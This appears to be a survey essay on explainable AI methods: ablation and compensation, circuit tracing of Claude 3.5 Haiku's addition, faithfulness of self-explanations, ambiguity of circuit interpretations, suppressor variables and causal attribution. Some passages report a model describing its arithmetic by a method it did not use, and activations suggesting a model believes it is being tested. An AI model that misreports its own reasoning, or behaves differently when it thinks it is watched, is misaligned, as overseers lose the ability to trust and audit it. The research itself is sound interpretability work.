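Interventions can also make an important component look unimportant. McGrath and colleagues found this in 2023 when they gave a language model prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is the amount the layer's output adds to the predicted word's score. The total effect is the change in the final score when they replaced the layer's output with values from other prompts, which is called ablation.

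McGrath and colleagues expected a layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. When they measured all the layers again after each ablation, they found that later layers had compensated. Attention layers move information between words, and after the one at position 18 was ablated, the one at position 20 contributed more than before. Some later layers that normally lower the leading word's score also lowered it less. The researchers called the compensation between attention layers the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, although it made up for only part of the loss.

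If ablating a layer changes the output only slightly, the layer may have contributed little, or another layer may have compensated for its removal. Ablation shows how the network would behave without the layer, whereas an explanation of an actual prediction concerns what the layer contributed when it was present. Auditors checking whether a model relied on forbidden information could remove one pathway, see no change and wrongly clear the model.

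These results concern causal pathways in the network, not in the world. McGrath and colleagues said that researchers did not yet understand well the extent to which networks also form causal models of their training data.

### A sum and its explanation

Simple addition provides a clear example of an explanation that sounds good but fails the mechanistic standard. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two pathways working in parallel. One approximates the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other computes only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

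Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it got its answer. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers also traced the answer of 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method.

Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such guidance. The answer about carrying therefore describes fairly well how many of the people who wrote the training data would have done the sum, but it is wrong about how the network did it. The explanation is also highly plausible and leads to the right answer, and it would help a pupil learn addition more than a true account of the network would.

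The difference matters more to someone who wants to know how the model might fail. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A network that combines a rough total with a last digit could get 85 if its estimate were too low or 105 if too high. It could make such mistakes even in sums that need no carrying.

Knowing the route also led to the discovery that the same feature affects both sums and citations, which the school method would not have suggested. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in text that contained no sum, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

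### Do a model's own explanations predict its behaviour?

Models' explanations of their own behavior may still be useful, even though one account of a sum was inaccurate. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, descriptions of cases such as patients who might have heart disease, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Other language models then predicted the first model's decision on another case from the same data, which differed from the original case in at most two features. These models made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it.

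The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, if accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, the score would be 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% over 7,000 pairs of cases. The models' own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same decisions, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

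However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive straight into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve into the men.

This test checks only outputs, so it cannot show that an explanation describes the right mechanism. The story about carrying would pass easily, because anyone who believed it would correctly predict that the model answers 96 to 36 + 60. A high score is good evidence that an explanation is useful for predicting similar cases, but much weaker evidence that it is useful for predicting very different ones.

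Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to improve such explanations by training. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether it changed the model's answer. For example, adding "secretly" to a story about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report might change the apparent motive from kindness to a wish for credit. They rewarded the model for mentioning the word in its explanation if the word had changed the answer, and for leaving it out otherwise. The correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and reached 0.69 on a set of questions not used in training.

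In another experiment, they trained models to predict whether an insertion would change the models' answers. The models became good at this, but still failed to mention the influential words when explaining themselves. Training that rewarded disclosure also generalized poorly from one type of insertion to another. One of the two models trained on random words improved somewhat on phrases meant to bias its answer, but the other did not, and training on the biasing phrases did not help with random words. As Cheah and colleagues acknowledge, the method uses influence on the output as a stand-in for the internal computation, so it too rewards an accurate report of an input effect.

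### Many accounts can fit one network

Tracing a network's mechanism is supposed to show which of several plausible explanations is true. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it can, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two input combinations that give 1.

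Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 that did so perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical operations, for more than 45,000 in all. They then started from the algorithms instead, using interchange interventions to test two of the 56 formulas for XOR. Both fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

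The problem grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping that passed the interchange test, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of mappings and interpretations, but going beyond about four operations brought no further reduction.

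Some of this ambiguity comes from the circuit test. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit with everything else deleted, which shows that the circuit could do the job alone but not that the complete network relies on it. The interchange test is harder to dismiss because it intervenes in the intact network, yet many incompatible accounts passed it too. It is unknown whether large language models have the same problem, since nobody can enumerate their circuits.

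Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies, including that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying entities and make identical predictions. This reply works when the competing explanations lead to the same action, but less well when an engineer wants to remove a biased shortcut and two perfect circuits place it in different neurons.

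They also consider stricter tests, such as requiring an account to cover every state of the network and to give a causal reason for each component it leaves out. Choosing the simplest account is not enough, because several may be equally simple, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an otherwise good account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has a unique internal explanation that other explanations should match. Each model does have only one set of weights, which determines what every neuron computes. But people want an explanation much shorter than the weights, and the experiments show that more than one can pass the usual tests.

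A related objection concerns how researchers match an algorithm's variables to a network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between the two can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm fits any network under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every output. A powerful enough map can identify the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm itself, and choose new activations that make the later layers give the required output. The researcher would then be attributing to the network a computation that the map performs.

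Experiments by Sutter and colleagues confirmed this. One task was to identify the indirect object of a sentence, such as the person who received a gift. Using complicated maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in language models whose weights were still random. They also fitted the algorithm to trained models that were too small to do the task.

The usual remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as the rotations that Pîslar and colleagues used. Linear maps avoid the problem, but the explanation then assumes that the network stores information linearly, and there is strong evidence that networks do not always do this. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, but they found that the maps needed for a perfect fit became simpler as training progressed. This suggests that it is more useful to look for the simplest map that makes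 an algorithm fit, and compare it with the simplest one for an untrained network, than to ask whether the algorithm fits.

### Activations that never occur

Patching can run the network on combinations of internal values that never occur, just as marginal Shapley values can at its inputs. The network may never produce an activation that is zero or far above its usual range. Interchange interventions are safer because they paste in a value that the network produced for a real input, but that value may never occur together with the rest of the activations in the run.

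Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such interventions can activate "dormant pathways", which are inactive in normal use. The experiment would then succeed, but the explanation would describe a mechanism that had nothing to do with the original output. According to Méloux and colleagues, defenders of the alignment method replied, among other arguments, that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network. That is a good answer for someone who wants to steer a model, but it is less helpful for finding out why the model rejected a particular applicant.

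The swap of Texas for California is open to the same doubt. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by pushing them to negative multiples of their usual values, and they had to inject some replacements more strongly, particularly when the replacement was not a US state. But random damage would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state they had put in. An intervention that produces a specific result predicted in advance is therefore much better evidence than one that only removes the right answer.

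### How much of a network can researchers trace?

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published were among the successes, and even those covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, according to Anthropic, and models now process far longer texts.

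The diagrams also describe the replacement model, which reproduces the original imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues note that their interventions guarantee that some features will respond as the diagram predicts, so they give most weight to changes in the original model's output. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, agree that this keeps the test partly independent of the explanation. If the Texas account had been wrong, the original model could have failed to answer "Sacramento".

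Šekrst and Geld are more critical of natural language autoencoders, a newer method that needs far less labour. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short English description, and another copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

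Some descriptions of a model's activations seem to show that it believes it is being tested. Anthropic researchers checked these descriptions by making prompts more or less realistic, and the descriptions changed as expected. But an activation that only registered artificial wording would have changed in the same way. Interventions provide some support for the method. When the researchers edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and steered the model to match, it ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This shows that the activation affects the rhyme, but it does not verify every claim in a description.

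Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions can be wrong, as Šekrst and Geld note. Its researchers read the descriptions for general themes instead of relying on single claims, and they check findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

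## The case for answering to the process that produced the data

Tracing a network's pathways shows how it reaches an output, but not why that computation gives good predictions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can interpret a model's weights, or attribution scores derived from them, without knowing the causal structure of the training data. People use explanations to check models, make scientific discoveries and decide what to change in the world, and Haufe and colleagues think all three require information about the data-generating process.

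In the simpler of their two examples, which they call Example B, X₂ is independent of the target Y, and

X₁ = Y − X₂

The best linear model gives each feature a weight of 1, because X₁ + X₂ = Y. X₂ carries no information about Y, but the model needs it to cancel the disturbance in X₁.

Suppose a shop's sales on Saturday (X₁) and Sunday (X₂) are independent, and Y is the weekend total. The best model is again X₁ + X₂. Any explanation that depends only on the function must be the same for the shop as for Example B, although Sunday's sales are part of the total and X₂ in Example B is unrelated to Y. So even a linear model with two weights, which many researchers would call interpretable, has no single interpretation unless we know how the data were produced.

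Haufe and colleagues also say that intervening on X₂ in Example B would leave the model's output unchanged. If X₂ rises by 1 in the world, X₁ falls by 1 and their sum stays the same, so the world-to-output effect is indeed 0. But raising X₂ by 1 only in the model's input, with X₁ held fixed, raises the output by 1. They therefore assume that the relevant intervention is on the real feature, which Janzing and colleagues deny.

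### Cancelling correlated noise

Example A is closer to real measurements. Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

X₁ = Y + H₁, X₂ = H₂

where H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with means of 0. Let their variances be 0.8 and 0.5 and their correlation 0.8. Only X₁ contains the target, but X₂ is evidence about the noise in X₁. The best guess at H₁ is 0.8 × √(0.8/0.5) × H₂, or about 1.012H₂, so the best linear classifier computes X₁ − 1.012X₂ and checks whether the result is positive. Scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 gives

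w₁ ≈ 0.70, w₂ ≈ −0.71

X₂, the feature unrelated to the target, gets slightly more weight than the informative one. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows that with other variances and correlations it can get more than twice as much. A classifier that had only X₂ would do no better than chance, but the subtraction cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29, which lowers the error rate from 13% to 3%.

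X₂ is a suppressor variable, like the carbohydrate in the breakfast example. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but equally common at every age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better by adjusting for age. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a similar example of a hypothetical model that detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise. Haufe and colleagues believe suppressors are widespread in real data, but nobody seems to have measured how often they seriously distort explanations.

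### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for attribution methods, the statistical association property. A method has it if

the score eⱼ marks Xⱼ as important ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent

A method must give a score of zero to any feature that is independent of the target, but it may also give zero to a feature that is associated with the target, for instance because the model ignores it.

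The argument for this requirement rests on how people read the scores. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around a single case. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced it, describes a doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to predict flu and decides whether to trust the prediction. If a method highlights age for a disease that has nothing to do with age, the doctor might reject an excellent model or wrongly conclude that age affects the risk.

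Many popular methods lack the property. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for how each method scores the features in Example A, and the variances and correlation above give these results:

| Method | What it measures | Result for X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the output per unit of the input | −0.71 |
| Marginal Shapley value | Average change in the output when the input becomes known | −0.71 × X₂ |
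| Permutation importance | Increase in squared error after shuffling the feature | 0.51 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest edit that reaches the decision boundary | Changes X₂ slightly more than X₁ |
| Pattern | Covariance between the feature and the output | 0 |
| FIRM | How much the average output varies with the feature | 0 |

LIME, conditional Shapley values and integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a reference input, also credit X₂.

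The zeros arise because the classifier removes from X₁ exactly the part that X₂ predicts, which makes its output independent of X₂. In the data, the average output is the same whether X₂ is high or low. Pattern and FIRM measure how the output varies with X₂ across the data, while the gradient and the marginal Shapley value measure how the output changes when X₂ changes and X₁ stays fixed.

### Reading the pattern instead of the weights

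The Pattern method, which Haufe and other neuroimaging researchers introduced in 2014, replaces each weight with a covariance:

aⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, f(X))

In Example A, the covariance of X₁ and X₂ is 0.506 and the variance of X₂ is 0.5, so the score for X₂ is 0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5 ≈ 0. The score for X₁ is 0.91. The weights show how to extract the signal from the measurements, and the pattern shows which measurements contain it.

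This distinction matters in electroencephalography (EEG), where every electrode picks up a mixture of sources. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, a study of systems that recognise imagined movements from brain signals, gives the same reason for preferring patterns, which is that a filter's weights may reflect noise to remove as well as importance to the task. It uses the pattern to check whether the signal comes from a plausible part of the brain.

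*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) compared explanation methods on 100 artificial datasets of 8 × 8 pixel images. The signal for the class appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a strong distractor, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right. Linear classifiers could use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left, but the study counted any credit an explanation gave to the right half of the image as a mistake.

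Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random informative pixel above a random uninformative one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the strongest signal, Pattern, FIRM and two versions of Pattern for neural networks scored close to 1, while LIME and permutation importance stayed around 0.6. Some methods gave much more credit to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal. The simulation shows that suppressors can dominate an explanation, but it is weak evidence that Pattern is the better method, because the correct answer was the arrangement of pixels that generated the signal, which is exactly what Pattern estimates.

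Newer methods extend the idea beyond linear models. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* adapts it to models that add up a separate curve for each feature. PatternLocal, by Gjølbye and colleagues, fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near one case, then uses the training cases in that neighbourhood to estimate how each feature varies with the linear model's output.

### Intervening on the other features

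Pattern looks at one feature at a time. Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley (short for "causal context Shapley") to take account of combinations without crediting suppressors. It has the same form as the Shapley value given earlier, but sets the features in S by intervention:

φcc(X) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)] )

For carbohydrate in the breakfast example, this becomes

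φcc(C) = ½ ( E[Y | C] − E[Y] ) + ½ ( E[Y | C, do(G)] − E[Y | do(G)] )

The first half is still zero. The second half is now zero too, because a glucose level set from outside is not evidence about breakfast or diabetes.

Glucose keeps its ordinary scores of +0.206 before the larger breakfast and +0.332 after it. Nothing in the graph causes breakfast (C), so setting it has the same consequences as observing it. Knowing about breakfast still makes the glucose reading more informative, but this counts toward glucose's score. The scores no longer add up to 0.235, the difference between the output and its average, and glucose's score still depends on breakfast although the output doesn't.

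Martin and Haufe treat the scored feature differently from the others and accept that the scores are then no longer additive. Intervening on the scored feature as well would give glucose a score of zero, because glucose does not cause diabetes in this model. A related method, do-Shapley, does intervene on the scored feature and gives both features zero. The cc-Shapley score for glucose therefore measures how informative the reading is, and would mislead anyone who took it for an effect on the patient's health.

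The method can also correct the sign for a real cause. Another artificial example by Martin and Haufe has three features: body mass index (BMI), blood glucose and long-term average blood sugar. In its equations, a higher BMI raises the probability of diabetes, from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at 35. Ordinary Shapley values nevertheless tend to be negative for a high BMI. This is because BMI also raises both sugar readings directly. Among patients with the same readings, diabetes is less likely in those with a high BMI, since their BMI partly explains the readings. The cc-Shapley value for BMI is positive.

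For a test on real data, Martin and Haufe used published measurements of proteins in cells, with a known causal graph for eight of them. They predicted the level of one protein, PKA, from the other seven. When PKC was the only protein considered, a high level of it went with slightly more PKA. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values were slightly positive. The graph connects PKC to PKA through several colliders, so collider bias is a reasonable explanation for the difference. But nobody knows the correct scores for these proteins, and Martin and Haufe computed both kinds on data simulated from a model fitted to the measurements. Their main evidence of success was that the cc-Shapley values agreed more closely with the one-feature analysis, an analysis they themselves consider insufficient.

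### Does a score of zero misreport the model?

The classifier in Example A uses X₂, and a classifier without it would make about four times as many errors. Suppose a laboratory replaces an instrument, and the noise in X₂ no longer correlates with the noise in X₁. The classifier will keep subtracting X₂, which now adds noise instead of removing it. If the variances stay the same, the error rate rises from 3% to 19%, which is higher than with X₁ alone. An engineer who had seen a score of zero for X₂ would have had no reason to check that instrument.

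Haufe and colleagues reply that their examples cast doubt on the idea of a model "using a feature", because the weight on a suppressor can make the output independent of it. This is a good reason to define "using", but the laboratory still needs to know about the weight. They also say that no single explanation can serve every purpose. For example, a developer who wants to remove unnecessary inputs needs a list of the features the model uses, including suppressors.

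In the paper on simulated images, Wilming and colleagues agree that influence scores can help with debugging. Like Hooker and Mentch, they object to changing one input at a time when features are correlated. They suggest crediting only features that are both associated with the target and important according to a conventional method. In the earlier example of two identical features, Pattern wrongly credits x₂, which the model ignores, because x₂ varies with the output. The combined method would drop x₂, but it would also drop suppressors. Listing the associated features and the important features separately would be more useful, because a feature that influences the model without being associated with the target is probably a suppressor or a mistake.

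The researchers also differ on whether an explanation should depend on the particular model. Gjølbye and colleagues replace the real target with the output of their local linear model, because using the target "would explain the task, not the model". Martin and Haufe use the real target, and their formula for cc-Shapley includes no trained network. They defend this as a way to focus on the process behind the data. Two hospitals with different networks for the same task would therefore get the same scores, even if one network ignored BMI. Martin and Haufe mention that the model's output could replace the target, but in the form they recommend, cc-Shapley cannot show that a network has learned the wrong thing.

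### Features that are associated with the target but do not cause it

A feature can satisfy the association property without affecting the target. *Feature salience* (2026) contrasts suppression with confounding, which does make a feature informative about the target. A watermark that partly covers the object in a photograph may be a suppressor, because the model has to correct for it to recognize the object. If photographs of one class come mostly from an agency that adds watermarks, the watermark is associated with the class, and the property allows it to receive credit. The yellow fingertips that predict gum disease would also satisfy the property, as would a high glucose reading, which is an effect of diabetes.

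Haufe and colleagues answer that the property is necessary but not sufficient. Someone who finds that a model relies on a suspicious feature still has to establish whether that feature is a cause of the target, an effect, a confounded feature or a suppressor. They argue that a method that cannot separate associated features from suppressors has already failed before that step. This is a fair defence of the property as a first filter, but the property gives little help to a doctor choosing a treatment, because an associated feature may be a symptom, and changing a symptom may do nothing for the disease.

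### Features that matter only in combination

Whether the property is even necessary is less clear. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X₁ × X₂. Knowing X₁ alone leaves Y equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the same holds for X₂, but together they determine Y. (Martin and Haufe use this equation to show that scoring features one at a time is not enough. With values of 0 and 1, each feature would carry some information by itself.)

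Each feature is independent of Y, so any method with the association property must give both features zero. The cc-Shapley value of each is Y/2, which is plainly a better answer, but it violates the property as Haufe and colleagues define it. Martin and Haufe prove a slightly different result, that a feature scores zero if no open path in the causal graph connects it to the target. The two requirements agree if every independence in the data reflects a missing or blocked path. They disagree here because both features cause Y despite being independent of it.

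The same thing happens in an example that Gjølbye and colleagues use to support PatternLocal. The features are

X₁ = s₁ + d, X₂ = s₂ − d, X₃ = d

where s₁, s₂ and d are independent, with normal distributions centred on 0. The target is 1 if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign and −1 otherwise. The best classifier checks the sign of (X₁ − X₃)(X₂ + X₃). For a case with s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 1, the gradient of this product is (1, 2, 1), which gives the suppressor X₃ as much credit as X₁. If d rises by 1 in the world, however, X₁ and X₃ rise by 1 and X₂ falls by 1, so the product changes by 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. In a simulation, PatternLocal's average score for X₃ was almost zero, while the gradient, LIME and a Shapley method all gave it substantial credit.

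PatternLocal correctly credits X₁ and X₂. But each of them, like X₃, is independent of the target on its own, so the association property would rule out crediting them too.

Wilming and colleagues admit in their paper on simulated images that the definition has difficulty with non-linear problems. If an object can appear anywhere in a picture, the information about its class may lie in the relations between pixels rather than in any single pixel. This difficulty also affects one of the purposes that Haufe and colleagues want explanations to serve. They describe a disease that depends on a complex interaction between unknown genetic factors. If none of those factors were associated with the disease on its own, a method with the property could not report them.

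### Where does the causal graph come from?

Replacing association with open paths in a graph solves the problem of interactions, but someone has to supply the graph, and mistakes in it can change the scores. An analyst who assumed that carbohydrate and glucose both cause diabetes would find that intervening on glucose gives the same result as observing it. Carbohydrate's score after the larger breakfast would then return to its ordinary value of −0.097.

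Martin and Haufe say that finding a valid graph usually takes expert knowledge, although an algorithm can sometimes recover it from data. They used such an algorithm instead of the true graphs in a test on 3,000 random linear systems with non-normal noise. Observing a second feature that was mainly a collider usually changed the apparent importance of the first, but intervening on the second feature did not. The method assumes linearity, which is seldom guaranteed in real data. It also assumes that no hidden variable causes two recorded variables, an assumption Martin and Haufe call "typically an oversimplification".

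Images are harder still, because the variables in a graph must have fixed meanings, and the same pixel may show an ear in one photograph and a wall in the next. The formula also takes a lot of computation, because it requires fitting two models for each feature and each set of other features, or 1,024 pairs of models for 8 features and more than 10 million for 20. Faster approximations may be possible, but Martin and Haufe did not study them.

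The argument for requiring a causal graph is that no method can avoid needing one. Collider bias depends on causal structure, which observations generally cannot settle, so no combination of data and model will remove the bias in every case. This is a convincing criticism of methods that promise causal conclusions from data alone. As practical advice, it helps most where people already understand the main causes, as doctors do with breakfast and blood sugar. A scientist using a network to look for unknown causes would have to supply much of the causal structure they were looking for before cc-Shapley could compute a score.

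## The case for letting the question decide, and for tracing both systems together

Most of the researchers discussed so far defend one standard for explanations in general. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right standard depends on what someone wants to know. In their view, marginal Shapley values suit questions about a particular model, while conditional values, which treat the known inputs as evidence about the missing ones, suit questions about the process that generated the data.

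One of their examples shows how far marginal and conditional scores can differ. The model computes x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃. Each input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and all three equal 1 in the case being explained. The marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.99, the conditional scores are about 1, 2.5 and 2.5, because learning either of those two inputs nearly reveals the other.

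### Mortality, loans and genes

Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict which of 25,535 participants in an American health survey would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, so the marginal scores for body mass index were zero. Its conditional scores were nonzero because it correlates with inputs the model used. Adding it to the list of features also reduced the other features' conditional scores. The conditional explanation of an unchanged model therefore depended on which unused variables the analyst included.

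Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional scores may help reveal when a model depends, through correlated inputs, on a sensitive feature that its developer left out. They add that an ordinary correlation analysis could do the same. Neither method would show why the correlation exists. For example, even if waist circumference predicts death in its own right, a conditional score would still give body mass index credit because the two are correlated.

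In the loan study, Chen and colleagues asked which scores would be more useful to people whom a lender rejects. They fitted a logistic regression to data from the lending site LendingClub to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal Shapley value and again by conditional Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages across all applicants, starting at the top of each ranking. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted log odds of default much further than following the conditional ranking.

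This result was almost guaranteed. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so a feature's marginal score is its weight times its distance from the mean. Replacing the feature with its mean lowers the log odds by exactly that amount, so no ranking could do better on this test. The test also changes only the applicants' records, not their circumstances. Age was one of the features, for example, and applicants can't change their age. The study confirms that marginal scores find input effects, but it doesn't show that applicants can use them to decide what to do.

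For the third study, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity and random noise. Then they fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that penalises the total size of its weights and so sets many of them to zero. Both kinds of score identified the 40 genes better than chance, but the conditional scores identified more of them at each point in the ranking.

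The advantage arises because Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and the gene it keeps may not be a planted one. Marginal scores give the dropped genes no credit, while conditional scores share credit across the group. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want the whole group on the list.

Conditional scores follow correlation, however, and correlation led to causes here because Chen and colleagues constructed the response from the genes. Every cause was on the list of features, the response affected no gene, and no hidden variable affected both the genes and the response. These conditions may not hold for a real drug. Suppose one subtype of leukaemia raises the activity of certain genes and separately makes patients respond better. Those genes would score well, but altering them would not improve the response. In the breakfast example, the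 conditional score for carbohydrate can even be far from zero when carbohydrate neither causes diabetes nor correlates with it.

Replacing Lasso with an Elastic Net also helped. An Elastic Net adds a penalty on squared weights, which tends to spread weight over correlated genes. Its marginal scores found more of the planted genes than Lasso's marginal scores, and did about as well as Lasso's conditional scores. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. A scientist who cares about the data can therefore choose a model that already reflects the correlations and explain that model faithfully.

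### Four things an explanation can be about

The phrase "true to the data" covers both finding features that vary with an outcome and finding features that cause it. Freiesleben (2022), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, keeps these apart. An explanation is either associative or causal, and it concerns either the model or the phenomenon that the model predicts. Freiesleben illustrates the four combinations with models that predict strokes:

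| Explanation | Question | Who might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Associative, model | How does X vary with the output? | A physician who doubts a prediction |
| Causal, model | How does intervening on X affect the output? | An insurer worried that customers could game the model |
| Associative, phenomenon | How does X vary with stroke? | A scientist looking for unknown predictors |
| Causal, phenomenon | How does intervening on X affect stroke? | A patient who wants to lower the risk |

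Freiesleben argues that people have to decide what they want explained before they can judge explanations, because a good answer to the wrong question is worse than a poor answer to the right one. In the breakfast example, the glucose reading varies with both the output and diabetes. Changing the reading changes the output but has no effect on diabetes, so a doctor who confused the last two rows of the table would treat a symptom instead of the disease.

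The grid helps diagnose the gene study, in which an associative method answered a causal question about the phenomenon because the simulation made the associative and causal answers agree. But "intervening on X" can mean either editing an entry in the record or changing what the patient eats, and the grid doesn't distinguish the two. Adding 50 units of carbohydrate to the record lowers the output by 0.34, while having the patient eat 50 more units leaves it unchanged. Both are causal facts about the output, so they fall in the same row.

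Some of the pairings in the last column are also debatable. The physician's question seems to belong in the second row, because she wants to know which features the model relied on, and she can't learn that from an association with the output. When Datta and colleagues removed gender from the inputs of an income classifier, gender's correlation with the output hardly changed.

### Can one causal model answer every question?

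Karimi holds that every question people ask of explainable AI is a causal one. On this view, researchers disagree about methods because they have neglected to look for the causal model that would settle the matter. Karimi lists six questions, in three groups:

| Subject | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What explains the distribution of the data? What underlying factors generate it? | Why are most successful applicants male? |
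| Model | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? | What do the weights do? |
| Decision | Why did the model make this decision? Why would it differ if the input had been different? | How can I change my loan rejection? |

Answering questions about the data requires a causal model of the world, while answering questions about the model requires a causal model of the network. Karimi groups the decision questions separately and doesn't assign them to either system. This leaves open which causal model to use in the loan example, where an applicant could change an entry on the form or the circumstances it describes.

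Karimi then states two theorems, which count an answer as accurate and complete only if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model of the data-generating process implies. According to the sufficiency theorem, full access to this model is enough to answer all six questions, provided that it has no cycles and no unmeasured confounders. According to the necessity theorem, any model that differs from the true one, in an equation or in the distribution of its noise, gets at least one of the six answers wrong.

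The breakfast example is a good test of sufficiency because all its equations are known. Suppose one hospital uses the linear predictor with both inputs, and another uses the best linear predictor from glucose alone, which is 0.15 + 0.0126(G − 115). For a patient who ate 60 units and has a glucose reading of 129, the outputs are 0.38 and 0.33. Changing the carbohydrate entry from 60 to 110 lowers the first output by 0.34 and leaves the second unchanged. The equations for breakfast, diabetes and glucose are the same at both hospitals, so knowing them is not enough to determine how the edit changes each hospital's output.

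Karimi's full proof avoids this problem by including the network's inputs, hidden units and outputs as variables in the causal model, although Karimi elsewhere calls the predictive model distinct from the causal model of the world. The theorem is then true almost by definition, because complete equations for the world and the network imply every answer about both, and Karimi defines an accurate answer as one that the equations imply. Karimi replies that the theorem sets an ideal, like the Bayes optimal classifier, which is the best possible classifier for a given problem and which real classifiers can only approach. That is a fair defence of having a target, but it leaves open which part of it a given person needs.

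The necessity theorem depends even more on its assumptions. Karimi assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, from which it follows immediately that a wrong model gets at least one answer wrong. Taken literally, the assumption can fail. For example, replacing + U with − U in the glucose equation changes the equation but no answer about breakfast, glucose or diabetes, because U has a symmetric distribution and its sign is arbitrary. The theorem therefore holds only if such pairs count as one model.

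Even where the assumption holds, the theorem concerns someone who wants correct answers to all six questions. It doesn't show that each question requires the whole causal model. Finding an input effect, for example, requires only the predictor. Karimi overlooks this partly by using Y for the output in some places and as if it were the target in others. In the proof, for instance, Karimi warns that Y might cause X. Diabetes does cause high glucose readings, but the network's output can't, because the network computes it from those readings.

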